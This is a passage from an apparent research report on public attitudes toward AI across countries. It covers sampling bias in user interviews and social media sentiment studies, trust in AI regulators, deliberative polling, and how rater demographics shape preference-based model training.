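In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the results of interviews with about 81,000 Claude users, far more people than in any survey discussed here except the World Risk Poll. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, but everyone interviewed already used Claude and had agreed to talk about AI.

The coverage formula applies here too, with people who don't use Claude in place of people who are offline. Suppose 10% of a country's adults use a chatbot and 80% of them are hopeful about AI, compared with 35% of everyone else. The true share is 39.5%. Interviews with users would show 80%, and the error would be

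0.90 × (80 − 35) = 40.5 points.

Interviewing ten times as many users would not reduce this bias. The sample would also miss people who tried the chatbot, disliked it and stopped, and they may have some of the strongest reasons for concern.

Long interviews can still reveal things that a national poll on job worries can't, such as which tasks a translator in Nairobi has already handed over to AI and whether clients now pay less. Such accounts can help pollsters write better questions for a random sample.

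Comparing countries is riskier, because Claude's users may come from different parts of the public in each one. Users in a country where they are mainly programmers and students may sound more hopeful than users in a country where many use Claude because their employer requires it, even if the two publics feel the same about AI.

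## What picture do social media give, and how far can it be trusted?

Studies of social media posts give conflicting pictures of what people think of AI, and none can show what share of a country's public holds a given view. In ChatGPT's first months, tweets about it were either mildly positive or more negative than everyday tweets, depending on how researchers measured sentiment. Most posts come from rich countries, and those from India, Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia come from a small, unrepresentative part of the public. Posts are better evidence of when people discuss AI and which topics they raise.

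### What studies of posts have found

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the nine weeks after its release on November 30, 2022. The 1.6 million users came from 117 countries, but 68% of the tweets were in English and only 4% in Spanish. One of OpenAI's own language models labeled 51% of the tweets neutral toward ChatGPT, 31% positive and 18% negative.

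Users in individualistic countries were more negative. The study measured individualism with Geert Hofstede's index, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores where people put themselves further ahead of the group. It estimated that the odds of a tweet being negative rather than neutral are about 27% higher in a country that scores 40 points higher. This fits the idea that Westerners worry more about AI, though the effect is modest.

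*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 6.9 million tweets in 14 languages, posted from June 2020 to May 2023. About 390,000 were in Spanish, 195,000 in Portuguese and 51,000 in Indonesian. The study kept only the 14 most common languages in its collection, and neither Hindi nor Swahili was among them.

A separate program for each language scored the tone of every tweet from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Because the programs differ, Murayama and colleagues compared tweets about AI with 50,000 random tweets in the same language. Tweets about chatbots scored lower than random tweets in every language except English and French. The gap was small in Spanish (−0.35 against −0.28), larger in Portuguese (−0.30 against −0.17) and very large in Indonesian (−0.37 against 0.12). Tweets about image generators scored higher than random tweets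 in all three of these languages, perhaps because mostly enthusiasts discussed those tools.

Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, found that tweets from December 2022 to June 2023 were largely neutral to positive and that negative ones became rarer. Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who covered a longer period, found that the discussion became more critical. The difference in period may explain part of the disagreement, and so may the difference in method. For example, a program that scores tone could count the tweet "terrible week, only ChatGPT got me through it" as negative because of its wording, while one that judges stance should count it as positive because it praises ChatGPT.

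Evidence from other platforms is thinner:

- On Weibo, China's main microblogging site, *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found that most people were neutral about AI and ChatGPT and 18.4% were negative.
- On Reddit, *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) used language models to sort posts from November 2022 to June 2025 by whether they expressed trust in generative AI.
- On TikTok, an analysis of 100 videos about ChatGPT, which Murayama and colleagues cite, found that many showed it doing tasks such as writing essays or code.

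Studies of single countries outside the West are much smaller. *Sentiment Analysis Classification of ChatGPT on Twitter Big Data in Indonesia* used neural networks to sort 7,604 tweets into positive, negative and neutral. *Análisis de sentimientos en redes sociales* (Cabrera Pasquel, 2024), a student thesis in Ecuador, applied sentiment analysis to posts about the use and progress of AI.

### Who is on the platform, and who posts

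Studies of social media posts miss people who are offline, as online panels do, and they also miss the many people who are online but don't use the platform being studied. In 2021, 40% of Indian adults were active on Facebook, compared with 87% of Americans (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*). Men made up 76% of the Indian users, so about 58% of Indian men and 20% of Indian women were active on Facebook. These figures come from Facebook's advertising tools and are approximate, because some Indians share accounts or misstate their gender.

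X, formerly Twitter, is smaller, with about 25 million users in Indonesia in 2024, or 9% of the population, according to industry estimates. Most internet users in Afrobarometer's telephone survey got news from social media, but many of them may read without ever posting.

Few people post about AI. Americans wrote 26% of the tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues could place in a country, and Indians wrote 8%. Per person, Americans wrote roughly 14 times as many as Indians. If Indians' share of users matched their share of tweets, about 125,000 Indians would have taken part, or one adult in 8,000.

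Their jobs were also unusual. Among users with an identifiable occupation, computer programmers wrote 14% of the tweets and graphic designers 9%. People in jobs that require more mathematics were more positive about ChatGPT, and people in jobs that require more writing were less positive. The attitudes in a country's tweets therefore depend partly on which professions use Twitter there.

Users in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands were among the first to discuss ChatGPT, while users in Brazil, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand joined late. Since users who joined later were generally less positive, a study that stops after two months may compare Nigeria's early enthusiasts with a broader group of Germans, which would make the optimism gap look larger than it is.

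Maps of sentiment can also mislead because they may reflect where people post most. *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024) found that most tweets about AI ethics from 2015 to 2022 came from the United States and Europe. California, New York, Massachusetts, Washington and Texas were the five American states with the strongest positive sentiment and also the five with the strongest negative sentiment. The more likely reason is that these states produce the most tweets, though the study attributes the pattern to strong feelings there.

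### From posts to percentages

Researchers who collect every tweet containing a keyword avoid having the platform's ranking choose their sample, but the ranking still affects what people write, because they reply to the posts it shows them. On December 10, 2022, a widely shared tweet described making a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Many writers, editors and art directors criticized it, which raised the share of negative tweets from those professions. If angry posts spread further than contented ones, someone scrolling through a feed will get a more negative impression than someone analyzing the whole collection. It is unclear how large this effect is for posts about AI in India or Brazil.

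Researchers must then work out where users live. Murayama and colleagues grouped tweets by language, which combined Portuguese users with Brazilians, Spaniards with Mexicans, and Americans with Indians and Nigerians who tweet in English. Rauchfleisch and colleagues used the location that people enter in their profiles, which identified a country for 45% of users. When the researchers read 500 of these users' full profiles, the country was right for 83%.

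Wrong guesses about users' countries may matter less than missing ones. Suppose 40% of Indian users are positive about AI, and 17% of the users labeled Indian live in places where 30% are positive. The measured share would be about 38%, only 2 points too low. But more than half of users have no country label, and nobody knows whether they resemble the rest.

Errors in reading the text can be larger. Murayama and colleagues checked each language's program by hand on 50 tweets. The programs were right for 68% of the Spanish tweets, 74% of the Indonesian ones and 80% of the Portuguese ones. With so few tweets, the margin of error on the Spanish figure is about 13 points.

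To see the effect, suppose 30% of tweets about AI are negative in both Spanish and Portuguese, and the rest are positive. If the program labels 68% of each kind correctly, the measured negative share in Spanish is

0.68 × 30 + 0.32 × 70 ≈ 43%

At 80% accuracy, the Portuguese share is 38%. Both figures are too high, and Spanish speakers look more negative only because the program classifying their tweets makes more mistakes. Comparing tweets about AI with random tweets removes only some of this error, because a program can be worse at classifying tweets about technology than tweets about football.

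Rauchfleisch and colleagues tried several ready-made sentiment programs, rejected them for poor accuracy, and instead used a language model that was right 87% of the time. That figure covers the whole collection, which is two-thirds English. Indian posts that mix Hindi and English in one sentence are probably harder to classify.

Automated accounts add a further distortion. Murayama and colleagues ran Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be automated, on the 218,949 users with more than ten tweets. It flagged 17.5% of them, which had posted about 48 tweets each on average. Removing these accounts cut 1.8 million tweets, a fifth of everything collected. Botometer misses some automated accounts and flags some run by people, and the researchers didn't check accounts with ten tweets or fewer.

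Some advertising also got through the filters. In Indonesian, the words most typical of positive tweets included "chatgpt_coin" and "gpt4erc", which look like names of cryptocurrency tokens, so some of the apparent enthusiasm about AI in those tweets was probably promotion.

### The error of a very large sample

Social media studies have millions of posts, so their results can seem more reliable than those of a survey of 1,000 people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why they often aren't. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, proved that the difference between a sample's average and the population's average is always

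error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which measures how much people's opinions differ, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the opinion.

The derivation gives each person two scores. The first is 1 if they post about AI and 0 if they don't, and the second is 1 if they are hopeful and 0 if they aren't. The hopeful share among posters minus the hopeful share among everyone equals the covariance of the two scores divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the posting score is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f) / f). The formula holds however people came to post.

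Suppose one million people post about AI in a country with a billion adults, half of whom are hopeful about it. Then f is 0.001 and σ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.01, the error is

0.01 × √(0.999 / 0.001) × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

The posts would show 66% of people as hopeful when the true share is 50%. The margin of error, calculated in the usual way, would be only 0.1 points.

Meng also calculates an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would typically be as far off:

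f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = (1 / 999) × 10,000 ≈ 10

A million posters would therefore tell us about as much as ten people chosen at random.

In this example, the highest possible correlation is 0.032, which would mean that everyone who posts is hopeful. A correlation of 0.01, about a third of that, means that hopeful people are about 1.9 times as likely to post as everyone else (0.13% of them post, against 0.07%). Such a difference is plausible for a subject that programmers like to discuss. Under random selection, the correlation in a country this size would typically be about 0.00003.

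Collecting more posts doesn't solve the problem if the same kinds of people write them. Even with ten million posters, the error would remain 16 points if hopeful people were still 1.9 times as likely to post. The formula also assumes that researchers read every opinion correctly, so it leaves out errors made by sentiment programs.

Meng's main evidence comes from the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large online survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied the same method to the 2024 election. In the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, the errors for Trump were more than ten times what chance would typically produce,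 while those in small states were within the normal range.

### The Facebook vaccine survey

Survey estimates of vaccination can be checked against official records, which is rarely possible for opinions. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three American surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. The largest recruited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. In late May 2021 it estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated, when the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). In April, its effective sample size was below 10, meaning its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

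A survey of about 1,000 people a week, drawn from a panel recruited at random by home address, was much more accurate. Its estimate was 4 points too high in May, and its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

The Facebook survey weighted its respondents by age and gender but not by education, and it had too many graduates. That can't fully explain its overestimate, because a Census Bureau survey that did weight by education and race still produced an estimate 14 points too high.

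The same Facebook survey did worse in India. Yang and colleagues found that it received about 25,000 responses a week between May and September 2021 and overstated vaccination by 37 points on average. Its effective sample size was 2. Even after weighting, 74% of respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults, and 75% lived in cities, compared with 31%. The correlation between responding and being vaccinated was lower in India than in the United States, but the error was larger because respondents were a far smaller fraction of the population.

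A random-sample telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week in India was also 14 points too high, and its effective sample size was 9. The firm weighted by education, income and rural residence, so the remaining error probably came from people not taking part. Probability surveys of AI attitudes can have the same problem where many people refuse.

The Facebook survey was much better designed than a collection of posts, because it invited random samples of active users and asked everyone the same question. Errors about AI need not be as large as the survey's errors about vaccination. Vaccination in 2021 depended heavily on living in a city and having a good education, and it is less certain how far opinions about AI depend on them.

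Researchers disagree about whether such data can still show trends. In Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), an earlier version of the Indian study, the Facebook survey measured the change from one week to the next far better than the level, with an effective sample size of about 1,900 for the change and 2 for the level. Bradley and colleagues found that the error in the American data grew over time, so the trend was wrong too. Both findings can be true because small weekly errors add up. In the United States, the weekly change was typically off by 0.7 points, which comes to about 10 points over 14 weeks. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that Meng's correlation can't be used to determine whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

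### Posts and probability surveys side by side

Studies that compare posts about AI with a probability survey of the same country and period are hard to find, though researchers have made such comparisons on other subjects. *Comparing covariation among vaccine hesitancy and broader beliefs* examines tweets alongside survey data and notes that people volunteer their views on Twitter, while surveys ask for them.

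The survey on AI closest in time to the social media data is American. In late 2022, 38% of Americans told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI. In roughly the same weeks, 18% of tweets about ChatGPT were negative and 31% were positive. The tweets give a much more positive impression, although the figures aren't equivalent because the tweets came from many countries and were about one product. No survey from the regions covered here matches as closely. The nearest is from early 2023, when Latinobarómetro asked people about robots.

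A rougher comparison uses Pew's 2025 results. For each language, the table shows how far tweets about chatbots scored above or below everyday tweets, and the share of adults in a country where people speak that language who were mainly concerned about AI two years later.

| Language and country | Chatbot tweets minus everyday tweets | Mainly concerned, Pew 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French, France | +0.08 | 35 |
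| English, United States | +0.06 | 50 |
| Spanish, Mexico | −0.07 | 35 |
| Korean, South Korea | −0.08 | 16 |
| German, Germany | −0.09 | 29 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | −0.12 | 48 |
| Japanese, Japan | −0.20 | 28 |
| Dutch, Netherlands | −0.41 | 34 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | −0.50 | 32 |
| Italian, Italy | −0.55 | about 50 |

Across countries, the correlation between how positive tweets were and how concerned people were is about −0.1, which is close to no relationship. If tweets reflected public opinion, it would be strongly negative. Tweets in English were among the most positive and those in Indonesian among the most negative, yet Americans were more concerned than Indonesians. Opinions could have changed in two years, but probably not enough to erase a strong link.

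Others claim the opposite, that social media are too negative about AI. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that artists, writers and other highly engaged users create the impression of a backlash while most people quietly adopt the technology. Its evidence comes largely from consumer polls, including the finding in Stanford's AI Index that 55% of people across 26 countries see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Those figures come from online panels, which tend to overstate enthusiasm in middle-income countries. Pew's surveys also find that strong opposition is a minority view in most countries, but they don't find a silent majority of enthusiasts.

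### What posts measure well

Social media posts are a good record of when people pay attention to AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* found that the number of Reddit posts jumped with the release of ChatGPT and again with GPT-4 in March 2023, and peaked around the model releases of April and May 2025. Murayama and colleagues saw sentiment drop in several languages at once in late March 2023, when Italy banned ChatGPT. An annual survey would have missed this drop, which lasted a few days.

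Social media posts can also show who joins a discussion, and in what order. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that discussion of ChatGPT became more negative because people who joined later were more skeptical, and that early users did not change their minds. The first claim is well supported, since later users had lower average scores. The second is less certain, because an average score for each user can't show whether that person's view changed.

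Social media posts can also show which subjects people raise with AI. Murayama and colleagues extracted about 508,000 exchanges with ChatGPT from screenshots that people had posted. In a hand-sorted sample, 36% were searches for information and 22% were requests for help with business or creative work. Common subjects included Brazilian elections and football in Portuguese, and Islam and medical questions in Indonesian. People share their most interesting exchanges, so these figures don't describe everyday use. But pollsters could use the subjects to choose examples that Indonesians or Brazilians would recognize in survey questions.

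Posts are also useful for finding organized activity. In Arabic posts, two of the most common topics concerned the sale of ChatGPT accounts, which opinion surveys are unlikely to ask about. Protest campaigns by artists also show up in posts, for example as a sudden wave of near-identical comments. A few thousand people can matter to a company or a regulator, but a random sample of 1,000 adults would probably include none of them.

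## Whom do people trust to regulate AI, and what follows for governance?

Most Indians and Indonesians trust their own country to regulate AI, while most Argentines and Brazilians do not. Nigerians trust the United States, China and the European Union far more than they trust Nigeria. These answers seem to depend more on what people think of each government than on what they know about AI, so the answers are of limited use in settling arguments about AI rules.

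### Trust in regulators in 2025

The table shows the percentage of adults who told Pew they had "a lot of" or "some" trust in each of four regulators to regulate AI effectively, according to Poushter and colleagues.

| | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
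| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Median of all 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

In India, 89% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI, the highest figure for any regulator in any country surveyed, and 71% had a lot of trust. But 51% of Indians distrusted China to do so, and the two countries have a long-running border dispute. In Argentina, no regulator had the trust of 40% of adults.

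Africans were the most likely to trust foreign powers. In Nigeria, 79% trusted the US and 79% trusted China, so at least 58% (79 + 79 − 100) trusted both rather than siding with one.

In an online poll reported by ISCA, 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, close to Pew's 74%. Online panels greatly overstate Indonesians' excitement about AI, but people who like technology don't necessarily trust their government more than others do. In the same poll, 81% of Singaporeans and only 31% of Americans trusted their governments. Pew's figure for Americans was higher, at 44%, perhaps because Pew asked about the country and not the government.

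### China's lead in 2026

In 2026 Pew found that a median of 43% of adults in seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the US and 34% for the EU. According to The News International, China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories.

The 43% median for China cannot be compared directly with its 27% median in 2025, because the 2025 figure covered 25 countries, many of them rich, and none of the five places where China led in 2026. Across the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey (the eight in the table and Turkey), the medians were 50% for the US, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. Compared with those medians, China's 2026 figure was only 4 points higher, while the US figure was 15 points lower. China led in 2026 mainly because trust in the US was low in the countries surveyed.

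Part of the American decline may be real. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in most of 36 countries, more people had a favorable view of China than of the US. Pew researcher Fagan also links the trust results to views of China, which improved in many middle-income countries over the past year. Repeating the question in Kenya or Indonesia would show how much has changed.

*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, says its result comes from 12 countries and regions. The published medians cover only the seven middle-income ones, and China may not lead in the rest. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a nearly opposite result from a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Most respondents thought China was ahead of the US in AI capability, but China trailed on trust. The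 two polls covered different countries, and trusting a country in general differs from trusting it to regulate AI.

### Is this just trust in government?

Trust in AI regulators depends heavily on opinions that have nothing to do with AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of people with an unfavorable view. Since 23% of all Turks trusted the US on AI, the share with a favorable view, F, must satisfy

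57 × F + 12 × (1 − F) = 23

which gives F ≈ 0.24. If that share doubled and nothing else changed, trust in the US as an AI regulator would rise by about 11 points, without any change in American AI policy.

Domestic politics has a similar effect. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the US, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did so in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office. Nigerians' low trust in their own country fits Afrobarometer's repeated finding that few Nigerians trust their political leaders.

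Trust is also linked to opinions about AI, though less consistently. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was 35 points in Greece, 24 in Argentina, 15 in Brazil and 12 in Indonesia. There was no statistically significant gap in India, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Across countries, high trust goes with low concern, and India is the clearest example. The same pattern was not measurable among individual Indians, perhaps because nearly all of them trusted their country, which left little room for a difference.

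Nobody seems to have measured how much of people's trust in AI regulation is specific to AI. Pew could estimate this by checking whether, among people equally satisfied with their government, that trust still varies with how much they know about AI.

### Does optimism count against strict rules?

In September 2026, the Google executive James Manyika said that the Global South, or the world's poorer countries, is "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West. *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that he attributed the difference to how people think the technology can benefit society. Manyika was describing attitudes, not regulation, but others could use his claim to argue that poorer countries should not copy the precautionary rules of rich ones. India's government takes a related position in its AI Governance Guidelines (2025),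 which list "innovation over restraint" among their principles.

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg made a similar argument about genetically modified crops in *Starved for Science* (2008). He argued that African governments had adopted Europe's caution about these crops, even though African farmers had much more to gain from them than European consumers did. Supporters of AI can make the same case for a program that helps a rural nurse diagnose tuberculosis. Delaying it for two years does little harm in a rich country with plenty of doctors, but may lead to many deaths in a country with few.

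Manyika's "a little bit" matches Pew's results better than the online poll Google commissioned, in which 80% of Nigerians were mainly excited about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, people in the non-Western countries were somewhat less concerned than Westerners and no more excited.

The surveys don't show that people want fewer rules, even where they are optimistic about AI. In most countries, the people most excited about AI also trust regulators the most. Some may be hopeful because they expect someone to keep AI under control. If so, dropping controls because people are optimistic would remove one reason for their optimism.

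Restless Development's youth survey had a similar result. Its respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and they overwhelmingly agreed that governments, not technology companies, should set the rules on AI and privacy, according to the researchers' article in Stuff. The sample was not random, but it shows that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still support regulating it.

In Pew's survey, people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Mexico trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the EU, by 15 to 45 points. Nigerians trusted the EU more than Nigeria by 26 points, and in Kenya and Argentina the two were about level. Opponents of importing Western rules could argue that people want rules written at home, but the survey supports that in only some countries. The results also don't show how strict people want the rules to be, because Pew asked who could regulate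 AI effectively, not whether people wanted more regulation or less.

The argument about medicine and delay is stronger without the opinion polls. If a diagnostic program saves lives, that is a reason to approve it quickly even where most people fear AI, and public enthusiasm doesn't make a program safe if it misdiagnoses patients.

### Does low awareness weaken the mandate?

The opposing argument is that people can't authorize a policy on something they have barely heard of. George Bishop found that many people would give opinions on a law that did not exist, and he argued in *The Illusion of Public Opinion* (2005) that much of what polls report comes from question wording and respondents' lack of knowledge. On this view, a survey showing that Kenyans are hopeful about AI doesn't authorize Kenya's government or a technology company to do anything.

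The Indian results partly support this. Only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard of AI, but 89% trusted India to regulate it. So at least 43% trusted India to regulate AI but did not say they had heard of it. The same calculation gives a minimum of 20% in Indonesia and 6% in Kenya.

Trust among people who had heard of AI can be estimated too. If t is the share of all adults who trust their country and a is the share who have heard of AI, then the share of aware people who trust it must be at least

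(t − (1 − a)) / a

This assumes that everyone who had not heard of AI trusted their country to regulate it, which is the least favorable case. Among people who had heard of AI, the share who trusted their country was then at least 76% in India ((0.89 − 0.54) / 0.46), 52% in Indonesia, 41% in South Africa and 4% in Kenya. Low awareness therefore can't account for the majorities in India and Indonesia, but trust among Kenyans who had heard of AI could be at almost any level.

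The finding on excitement is much less certain. Only 16% of Indian adults were mainly excited about AI, and by this calculation, it is possible that none of them had heard of it before the interview.

Low awareness of AI also weakens the case for caution. In 2021, 51% of Eastern Africans expected AI to do mostly harm, but many were reacting to a sentence about robots. If Nigerians' limited knowledge of AI is a reason to dismiss their optimism, limited knowledge is also a reason to dismiss this fear.

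A more basic objection is that democracies count the votes of people who know little about, for example, monetary policy. A knowledge test for voters would mainly exclude people who are poor or had little schooling. The reply is that an election authorizes particular people to decide and lets voters remove them later, while a poll gives respondents no such control. If a company cites a survey as evidence that a country welcomes its product, respondents can't withdraw their answers once they learn more.

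No one can predict how learning more about AI would change people's views, because people who are more aware of AI tend to be more optimistic than others in their country, but countries with higher awareness tend to be more concerned. The mostly positive Gallup results that Chalfant reports don't resolve this, because they leave out people who have not heard of AI.

### Informing people before asking them

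Some researchers conclude that governments should help people learn about an issue and then ask what they think. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed a method for this in 1988, the deliberative poll. In *When the People Speak* (2009), he argues that an ordinary poll shows people's views when they have thought little about a subject, while a deliberative poll shows what they would think after considering it under good conditions.

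In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample and invite its members to a meeting, usually over a weekend, paying for their travel and time. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they answer the original questions again. The researchers also compare the people who came with those who declined, to check that the participants still resemble the public.

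Asking the same people twice makes changes easier to detect. Suppose 400 Kenyans take part, 15% of them become mainly concerned about AI, and 5% stop being mainly concerned, for a net rise of 10 points. If b and c are the shares who switch in each direction and n is the number of participants, the margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n) = 1.96 × √((0.20 − 0.01) / 400) ≈ 4.3 points

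If concern rose from 30% to 40% between two separate samples of 400, the margin of error on the change would be about 6.6 points. The researchers would also need a comparison group that did not attend, because news about AI could change people's minds in the meantime.

The method can work in poorer countries. In Tanzania in 2015, Fishkin and colleagues brought together several hundred randomly chosen voters from across the country for two days to discuss how to use revenue from natural gas. Organizers can replace written briefings with films where many people can't read. AI companies have also held forums of this kind on how chatbots should behave.

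Critics object that whoever writes the briefing controls the result. This is a serious problem for AI because many of the best-informed experts work for companies that sell it. A briefing about tutoring and diagnosis would probably lead people to different opinions than one about surveillance and fraud. Fishkin's answer is to have an advisory group of people with opposing interests approve the materials, and to publish them. In Kenya, that group could include trade unions, hospitals and local software firms as well as Google.

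Others object that a few hundred informed people no longer represent the millions who did not take part. The participants' conclusions are best understood as advice about what the public might come to think. A government that acted on them would still have to persuade everyone else. Ordinary surveys are still needed to show how much the participants' views differ from the public's.

Delay is another concern. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", warning that they and the public would lose influence over AI if it kept advancing without common rules (UN News, 2026). But a deliberative poll takes months, much less time than the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to law. Governments could pass basic rules first and hold the forum before revising them.

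Asunka and English write that African citizens' priorities "must drive the agenda from the outset". They rely on Afrobarometer's ordinary surveys, which cost less than forums would and cover far more countries. The two methods would work well together because a survey can identify where people are worried or unsure, and a forum can test whether they still hold those views after discussion.

### Which publics do governance documents cite?

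Major AI governance documents seem to make little use of representative surveys. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists dozens of contributors, including officials, experts and UNESCO staff, but no polling organization. Akana and King'ori's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* describes stakeholder consultation before the strategy's adoption in July 2024. Such consultations usually reach ministries, companies, universities and advocacy groups, but rarely farmers or market traders.

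The strategy's executive summary calls for a "people-centric" approach but cites no survey of what Africans think. In the foreword, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy calls Africa's population "young and tech-savvy". The population is young, but nearly half of the adults in Afrobarometer's surveys of 2021 to 2023 never used the internet. The World Risk Poll's results for Africa had been available for two years and showed widespread fear of AI.

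The strategy is nevertheless evidence that strict rules are not only a Western concern. It calls for AI regulation at national and regional levels, technical standards for safety, and African-led research on the risks to African people, labor markets and values. That research could include a question on AI in Afrobarometer's next survey round.

Before India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the government invited the public to suggest priorities through MyGov, its online consultation site. Only people who were online and had heard of the summit were likely to contribute. Fewer than half of Indian adults had heard of AI in Pew's surveys, so the contributors can't have been typical of the country. It is unclear whether the organizers used any representative survey.

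The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) to assess the evidence on AI for governments without recommending policies. Of its 40 members, 14 come from India, Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. They serve in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their countries' governments or publics. The executive summary of the panel's first report gives the number of people who use AI each week (more than a billion) but cites no survey of what people want from AI or fear about it.

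The panel's omission matters because one of its main findings is that most countries lack the capacity to influence how AI develops. The panel discusses that capacity in terms of computing power, expertise and data, but knowing what the public wants is also part of it. A negotiator from Ghana who can cite a national survey has a better claim to speak for Ghanaians than one who can cite only a consultation with experts. The United Nations says the panel will publish further assessments and thematic briefs, and one of them could review existing surveys of public attitudes.

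## Whose preferences shape what AI systems are trained to do?

Some of the people who help train AI models live in poorer countries, but they mostly apply rules that companies in rich countries wrote. Several projects have instead asked people what they want from a model, but these projects recruit online and usually in English, so they reach few people in India, Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Probability surveys do reach people in these places, but their questions are about how people feel about AI, not how it should behave.

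### How preferences enter a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it toward an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or rules it should follow. Much of this training relies on raters, who read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices, a second program, the reward model, learns to score answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

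P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If 60% of raters choose A, its score is higher by ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.4. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If that training goes far enough, the model gives answer A almost every time, although 40% of raters wanted B. Developers limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior.

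The mix of raters can determine which answer a model is trained to give. Suppose 80% of Americans but only 30% of Indians prefer answer A to answer B. If nine in ten raters are American and the rest are Indian, 75% of raters choose A. If the raters match the two countries' adult populations (about 270 million and 1 billion), only 41% choose A, and training favors B.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares where raters lived in early studies. The 28 people who gave most of the feedback in an Anthropic study were all American, and DeepMind's raters were all British. Of the OpenAI raters who gave their details, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States. But they followed OpenAI's instructions on what makes a good answer, so their choices are weak evidence of what Filipinos or Bangladeshis want.

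Developers also train models on written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles called a constitution, some of which come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that guides training and evaluation. Company staff write most of these principles, but they sometimes consult the public and turn the answers into new principles.

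### Attitudes to AI and preferences about its behavior

Knowing that someone is worried about AI doesn't reveal their preferences about a model's behavior, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to write a fake message from their bank. A Brazilian who worries about fraud may want chatbots to refuse more requests, while one who worries about losing a job may not care what they refuse. A Nigerian who is excited about AI may still want it to be strict about religion.

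Pew, Gallup and the World Risk Poll mostly measure attitudes because they need short questions that anyone can answer, including people who have never used a chatbot. Such people can say whether thinking machines frighten them, but would find it hard to choose between two chatbot answers about abortion without seeing them. The closest these surveys come to measuring preferences about AI is asking which uses people oppose or whom they trust to regulate it.

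People who state a preference about a model's behavior don't always choose accordingly. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people how important various qualities were in a chatbot, then had them rate real answers. Their importance ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Most agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which scored 54 on average.

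### Whose opinions do models' answers resemble?

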